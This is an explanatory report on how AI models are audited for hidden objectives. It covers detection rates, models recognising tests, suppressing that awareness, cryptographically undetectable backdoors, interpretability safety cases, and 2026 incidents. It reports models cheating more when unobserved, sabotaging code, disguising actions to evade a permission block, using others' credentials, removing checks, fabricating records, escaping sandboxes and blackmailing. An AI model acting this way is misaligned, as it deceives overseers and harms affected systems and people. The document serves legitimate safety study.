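Even among the planted flaws in AuditBench, the investigator's success depended heavily on how the flaw had been trained in. The easiest models had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, and the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on them with its best tool. On the hardest models, it averaged 22.2% across all tools. If these were detection rates, a clean result would reduce a 10% prior to 1.5% for the easiest models and 8% for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best matches how hard future models will be to audit.

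Natural flaws probably lack some of the features that make the first group easy. A model that has read descriptions of its own behaviour can learn to describe it as well as do it, and confesses more readily even after training against confession. If an objective develops while a developer rewards good answers, the model may not have read any descriptions of it. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work from 2025 by Minder and others, in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after narrow training. The agent inferred the subject of the training significantly more accurately than methods that relied on prompting the model. Researchers who plant a flaw have a copy of the model from just before they planted it, but a natural objective might develop gradually, with no obvious point for the comparison.

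Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor had similar advantages in their own test. When they gave one saboteur the opening "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. They suspect that such openings may work only because of how they trained the saboteurs, and might fail on more realistic ones. The saboteurs also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. The incriminating statements were probably not essential, though, because the auditor also caught all three models committing sabotage.

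In other ways, natural flaws may be easier to find, since nobody has trained the model to conceal them. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes several that OpenAI's automated auditors found. Models had used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. But these findings don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the auditors missed.

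Two teams could roughly estimate how many flaws they both missed by auditing the same model separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. The first team has then found 10 of the second team's 25, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are about 50. The teams have found 35 between them, so they have missed about 15. This assumes that the flaws one team finds are no easier than average for the other to find. If both teams tend to find the blatant flaws and miss the well-hidden ones, the true number is higher.

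### When a model recognises the test

A clean record can also mislead because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The most recent figures for Anthropic's models date from November 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, there was evidence that it internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge model scored it, so the count can include awareness the model never voiced. The blogger cheema, who quotes these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

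Counting only the times a model voices suspicion that it is being tested would miss some evaluation awareness. Claude Opus 4.6 voiced such suspicions less than its predecessor, but Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, says the model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model voiced awareness so often that the tests were unreliable.

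Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models heed warnings, and compared the results with similar situations from real programming work. According to Infobae, the models voiced awareness of a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. Yet all six heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their guesses about what the test measured seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

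A model that behaves better when it suspects a test is more worrying for an auditor, and Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, may be an example. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of peralice's other traps, which at first made it seem possible that Anthropic had solved the problem, but it did cheat on a task from an ordinary benchmark that had exploitable flaws and wasn't designed as a trap. The post describes these findings as very tentative and based on a couple of days' work.

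A good test result is ambiguous when the model has also become more aware of being tested. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model may be much better behaved, better at recognising such scenarios, or both. It voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

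Excluding the 43% of transcripts that show awareness leaves about 1,200 of the 2,100, which raises the 3/*n* limit from 0.14% to 0.25%. The loss may matter more than this increase suggests, because the transcripts that a model recognises as tests aren't a random selection. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the clear cases of voiced awareness are mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those designed to suggest a test. A dangerous aim would be most likely to show in extreme scenarios, so the audit may lose its most informative tests. The other 1,200 transcripts are no help if a model sabotages only when it is certain that it is in real use, a strategy that Treutlein and colleagues consider possible.

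### Suppressing awareness

Researchers can use white-box methods to weaken a model's unspoken awareness of being tested, as well as to detect it. They find a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes tests from real use, and weaken it while the model runs. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), this made a small Llama model worse at telling the two apart, with a modest loss of accuracy on other tasks. But it also biased the model towards treating everything as real use or everything as a test, depending on which way it was steered.

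The blackmail test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how much suppression can change a result. By the 3/*n* rule, its 180 runs without blackmail are compatible with a rate of up to 1.7%, but the rate was 7.2% after Anthropic removed the directions for "fake" and similar words. The 1.7% limit was valid for a model that could represent the scenario as fictional, and much too low once it couldn't. (Removing those directions may also have had other effects, so 7.2% isn't necessarily the rate in a real office.)

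Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested doesn't always make the model look worse. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppression barely changed the self-preservation score of an open model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, while strengthening awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Words that indicate awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the model's normal responses, so there may have been little to suppress. These results suggest that awareness can distort this test but didn't make the original score artificially low.

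### Flaws that no efficient method can find

Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested wouldn't help if its hidden behaviour is triggered by a bank's signature, because the behaviour won't appear without the signature, whether or not the model recognises the test. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls a model's training can plant a flaw that no efficient method can detect. For some kinds of model, this holds even with full access to the weights.

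A proof shows that no practical audit can be certain to find every flaw a saboteur could plant. The proof is much less relevant to models nobody sabotaged, because it depends on someone deliberately hiding the flaw and keeping a secret that others lack. Ordinary training has no such secret. It strengthens whatever improves the score, and responding to a signal that never appears in training doesn't improve the score. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect undetectable flaws to arise by accident.

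A model could still develop an aim that it acts on only in conditions auditors can't reproduce. For instance, it might check for a valid signature before treating an instruction as real. Auditors couldn't forge the signature, but the steps for checking it would be in the model's calculations, and ordinary training would have created no pressure to disguise them. A white-box audit might find those steps even though no black-box test could trigger the behaviour.

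It may also become harder to rule out sabotage of a model. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data and write research code for their successors. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could insert bugs in this work and make the next generation less safe. A capable enough model might plant a flaw that auditors couldn't detect in the finished successor. They would then need reliable records of how the training data and code changed, and who or what changed them.

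### Which doubts transparency would remove

Greater transparency would help most with evaluation awareness. An auditor who could see which situations a model thought were tests would know which good behaviour to discount, and could repeat those tests while suppressing that awareness. Black-box auditors can make their tests more realistic, but according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next.

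Transparency could also reveal what a model conceals under questioning. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) describes a model that always uses the word "incidentally" when it answers physics questions, and convincingly denies having this goal unless it receives a password. The team argues that a model that deceives strategically probably has to represent both the truth it is hiding and the fact that it is being deceptive. A lie detector that reads activations could then flag the denial without the password.

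But seeing further into one model wouldn't increase the number of saboteurs audited from three to 59. Only auditing a larger number of flawed models can narrow that uncertainty. Seeing further also wouldn't supply the prior, although researchers who understood how training produces objectives could estimate it better. They might also be able to say which kinds of deception their model organisms leave out. For that, they would need the transparency about the training process that Hubinger describes, rather than a better view of the finished model.

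White-box tools also have detection rates, and FAR.AI's team thinks there has been too little research on how well a lie detector trained on one set of examples works on others. The team thinks black-box monitors may work better on new examples because they usually start from language models with broad knowledge of the world. A detector that catches 99% of planted lies may still miss a new model's lies if they look different in that model's activations.

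## What published audits and audit rules require today

Developers release models despite these uncertainties. Outsiders learn about the audits mainly from system cards, which developers publish alongside new models. The main alignment conclusion in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.

This is a claim about harm, so it doesn't rule out a hidden objective in any of the three senses distinguished earlier. A model could have a hidden objective and still pose a low risk of catastrophe if the objective were fairly harmless, or if other safeguards would probably stop the model from acting on it.

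### How Anthropic audits a model

Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated behavioural audit that puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far, and is much less likely than recent models to overstep its limits or do things that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had also extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but says the testing still has limits.

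Such scores rank models against one another, and the ranking depends on the test. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests to help with security tasks less often than any other model in the comparison. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes a November 2026 post in which Anthropic concedes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The company explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. It also warns that small choices in test design, such as the order of multiple-choice answers, can change the result.

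Anthropic also examines its models' internals. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features among its tools. Auditors can use them to interpret behaviour they have already seen. For instance, after a safety mechanism stopped an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from starting a process with elevated permissions, the model agreed that the block was appropriate, but then tried to get round it by disguising what it was doing. During episodes like this, Anthropic found active features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion, which indicated that the model internally represented its behaviour as deceptive even where its text left this unclear.

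With Mythos 5.2, Anthropic applied white-box methods more systematically, scoring every audit transcript from 1 to 10 for internal states such as awareness of being tested. On this scale, quoted in cheema, a score of 1 means the state is absent, and scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or higher requires a connection to a concrete choice, and Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or higher.

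Requiring a connection is sensible, since "leverage" can appear in a model's activations without any blackmail. But the investigator sees only the activations that the audit's scenarios produce, so if an objective left no trace in them, the investigator would have nothing to score.

Outside evaluators also test Anthropic's models before release, though not necessarily for alignment. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 through an interface for ten business days and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. METR states that the summary doesn't attempt to assess whether Opus 5.5 has any particular alignment properties. A developer's announcement that METR has tested a model is therefore not, by itself, evidence about a hidden objective.

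Outsiders may also test a different version of the model from the one customers get. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, which was better at AI research than the released model. This difference matters less for a test of ability, because a stronger version gives a cautious estimate of what the released model can do. It would matter more for a test of objectives, because further training could change them in either direction.

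### The argument behind "low"

The Opus 5.5 card refers readers to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for its reasons. The report divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims, and it makes quite different claims about pervasive misalignment and context-dependent misalignment.

For severe pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, Anthropic claims that its models very probably have none. It offers four grounds for this:

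| Ground | How likely such misalignment is, on this ground |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training these models had | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Only the last ground comes from auditing the models in question. Some invented numbers can show how much the conclusion depends on it. Suppose someone starts at 50%, that each "unlikely" ground would on its own lower this to 10%, and that each "somewhat unlikely" ground would lower it to 30%. In odds, these are 1 to 9 and 3 to 7. If the four grounds are independent, the odds multiply:

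1/9 × 1/9 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 1/441

The probability of misalignment is then about 0.2%. Without the alignment assessment it is 2%, which many people would still call very unlikely. If earlier audits share that assessment's blind spots, the first ground might also have to be dropped, which would raise the probability to about 16%.

Thezvi reports that Anthropic regards its alignment assessment as weaker evidence for Mythos 5.2 than for earlier models, because the new model is more capable. Anthropic kept its conclusion because it judged that the argument had more support than it needed. Thezvi agrees for now, but worries about a method that starts from the previous argument and considers only what has changed. Each change may look too small to matter, so the company could keep repeating the argument after it stops being credible.

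Anthropic claims that the expected harm from severe context-dependent misalignment is low, not that such misalignment is probably absent. The model that waits for a bank's signature is an example. Anthropic's claim could be true of it if the signature would probably never arrive, or if someone would probably stop the model when it did. Anthropic lists as a limitation that some forms of this misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

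The two parts of the argument also rely on safeguards to different degrees. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from pervasive misalignment. These safeguards include automated monitoring of how its staff use the models, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes. The argument about pervasive misalignment therefore depends heavily on Anthropic being right that the model isn't pervasively misaligned. This makes the audit most important for pervasive objectives, which are also the easiest to find because they can affect behavior in many contexts.

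### A safety case that looks inside the model

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The risk report largely takes this form. In 2024, Anthropic sketched three safety cases for a harder situation, in which developers can't rule out that a model could cause a catastrophe or undermine the tests meant to reveal that ability. One sketch relies on interpretability. Its evidence is hypothetical and assumes that the experiments turn out well, so it shows what auditors would need rather than what they have.

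The imagined developers first extract features from every layer of the model. They list concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas, and look for features that match. A weaker AI that has not raised concern in sabotage tests helps label the features. People then examine the candidates and sort them by how alarming they are. They rate deception as a moderate concern, because that feature will often be active in harmless contexts, and an intention to carry out a harmful plan as a high concern.

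The developers monitor these features whenever anyone uses the model. If a high-concern feature activates, the software ends the session, and researchers study the session where privacy agreements allow. If this happens more than a few times, the developers withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

That rule would require a very low rate of false alarms. On a service with a billion conversations a month, a feature that was wrongly active in one conversation in a million would end 1,000 harmless sessions a month. Limiting these to five a month, for example, would require a rate of at most five in a billion. A developer who relaxed the rule would have to decide how many alarms to dismiss as false.

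The sketch also includes a test for models that behave differently when they think nobody is checking. The developers give the model the same task twice, telling it once that it is in a test and once that it is talking to a real person without monitoring. Each time, they strengthen the features that are active when the model treats a statement as true, so that it acts as if it believed what it was told. If the model performs no better in the supposedly unmonitored version and never takes an opportunity to misbehave there, the developers conclude that it isn't adjusting its behaviour to the test.

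In the audit of Mythos 5.2, such a comparison could estimate how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, an estimate cheema finds missing. The method would itself need checking, because strengthening a feature for truth might make a model agree with a statement without acting on it. In that case, the two versions would give the same result for the wrong reason.

In Anthropic's sketch, the developers test their whole procedure on three model organisms that they consider representative of the most plausible kinds of malign AI. The people running the procedure don't know how those models were trained. In every case of misbehaviour, some feature of concern must be active, and in one version of the test the developers also show that switching those features off prevents the harm. The sketch relies on this test instead of assuming that the features are the real units of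 the model's thinking or that the list of them is complete. In a separate game, one team then tries to get a misaligned model past all the safeguards.

Even the safety case that relies most on seeing inside the model depends on a detection rate. Planted flaws test whether the candidates found by enumeration are good enough. Catching all three model organisms would establish little more about that rate than catching three saboteurs did in Anthropic's experiment, and nobody knows whether those organisms are representative.

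The imagined developers also never use the features in training, so that the model doesn't learn to suppress them. An outside auditor with access only to the finished model would have to take this on trust, because checking it requires the training records.

Anthropic says that none of its three safety case sketches fully succeeds, and that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. A safety case should ideally state an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe, but Anthropic left the limit blank because the evidence for one did not exist.

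### An audit and the incidents that followed

Events in 2026 made it possible to compare Anthropic's statements about one model with the model's behaviour. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June, it reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that the model showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. In the system card, Anthropic (2026) first summarised the alignment risk as "low", then corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the detailed assessment.

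Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, repeated the "very low" rating for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins during cybersecurity tests. The Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 was one of the models responsible, and that a malicious software package the model had published ran on 15 systems. The earliest test was in April, so Anthropic published both cards without knowing about at least some of what had already happened.

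| Date in 2026 | Model | Anthropic's rating of alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | Nothing new of concern compared with Fable 5 |
| 30 July | | *Anthropic discloses the incidents* |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Low |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change in rating from "very low" to "low" to greater uncertainty after the disclosures. Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores yet, but its rating did not return to "very low". This is reasonable, because the incidents raised doubts about how much Anthropic's evidence could reveal, and a better score on similar tests doesn't remove those doubts.

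The incidents do not show a hidden objective. The models were doing hacking exercises, and the assigned task is enough to explain why they attacked something. They could reach real systems because people had set up the tests incorrectly. To infer a hidden objective, an investigator would need behaviour that the task doesn't explain, preferably in several different settings, and no such behaviour is known in these cases.

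But the faulty set-up isn't a complete explanation either. It explains how a model could reach a real system, but not why it would continue when there were signs that the system was real. Anthropic seems to have changed its mind about this. In a list of criticisms reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says the company told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from that claim.

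Most plausibly, the models pursued a goal people had given them and showed too little regard for limits. Anthropic's auditors had seen that tendency. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic described reckless actions in service of users' goals, with internal signs that the model recognised them as transgressive. The audit had therefore identified roughly the right fault, including what was happening inside the model, but Anthropic still rated the risk as very low. Anthropic lacked a good estimate of how often the fault would appear, and how much damage it could do, in a test connected to the internet by mistake.

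Later tests suggest that the fault was common under conditions that favoured it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in a weakened sandbox, mostly on tasks that a model could solve only by escaping, and it used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios. For later models, Help Net Security reports rates of 21% for Mythos 5.1, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. The Mythos 5.2 card also covers whether the model tends to publish harmful material to public package registries, as Mythos 5 had done. Each of these tests checks for one named behaviour, so neither would reveal an aim that nobody suspects.

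According to Ryan, the company also temporarily stopped many of the tests that give models internet access, and it now uses real-time monitoring for those that need it. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an assessment of the cybersecurity incidents and a report from 9 October on other unintended actions by Claude in evaluations and internal use. Disclosures like these give outsiders a record of what the models did when nobody had designed the situation to test them, which no audit can provide.

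### What the rules give an auditor

Companies decide most of this themselves, but laws and public commitments have begun to set some requirements. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models and sets stricter duties for the most capable, which it classes as posing systemic risk. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

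The article doesn't require anyone to understand how a model works, or to reach a given level of confidence that the model has no hidden objective. But because it refers to the state of the art, it could require more as methods improve. If white-box tools became clearly better than conversation at finding planted objectives, a developer that used only conversation would find it harder to argue that it had complied. At present, the mixed results in AuditBench would give that developer a fairly good defence.

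Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. This could let a public auditor see much more than METR saw of Opus 5.5, but the extent of that access depends on the request, and the article does not specify what the auditor must be able to conclude.

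California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 instead requires large developers to publish information about their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none can comply by saying so. "Transparency" in the law's title means openness about a company's procedures. This is unrelated to Lipton's sense of the word, since a company could publish everything it knows about a model without anyone understanding how the model works.

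State requirements may change. Calvin also objects to a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which he says would override significant parts of state law.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that its signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These provisions establish who does the checking and who hears about it, but not how much access the auditor gets. The auditor could have ten days of conversation with the model, or a year to study its weights and training data.

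Embedded evaluators could see considerably more. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could in principle examine training records, compare copies of a model saved during training, and find out whether developers had trained against the detectors they now rely on. They could also see incidents before the company decides how to describe them. The terms of access determine whether they can do any of this and whether they are free to publish an unwelcome result.

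An unfavourable audit may not stop a release. Calvin points out that the current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, no longer commits the company to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Under such a policy, if an auditor reports that nobody can rule out a hidden objective, the company may take that into account but can still release the model.
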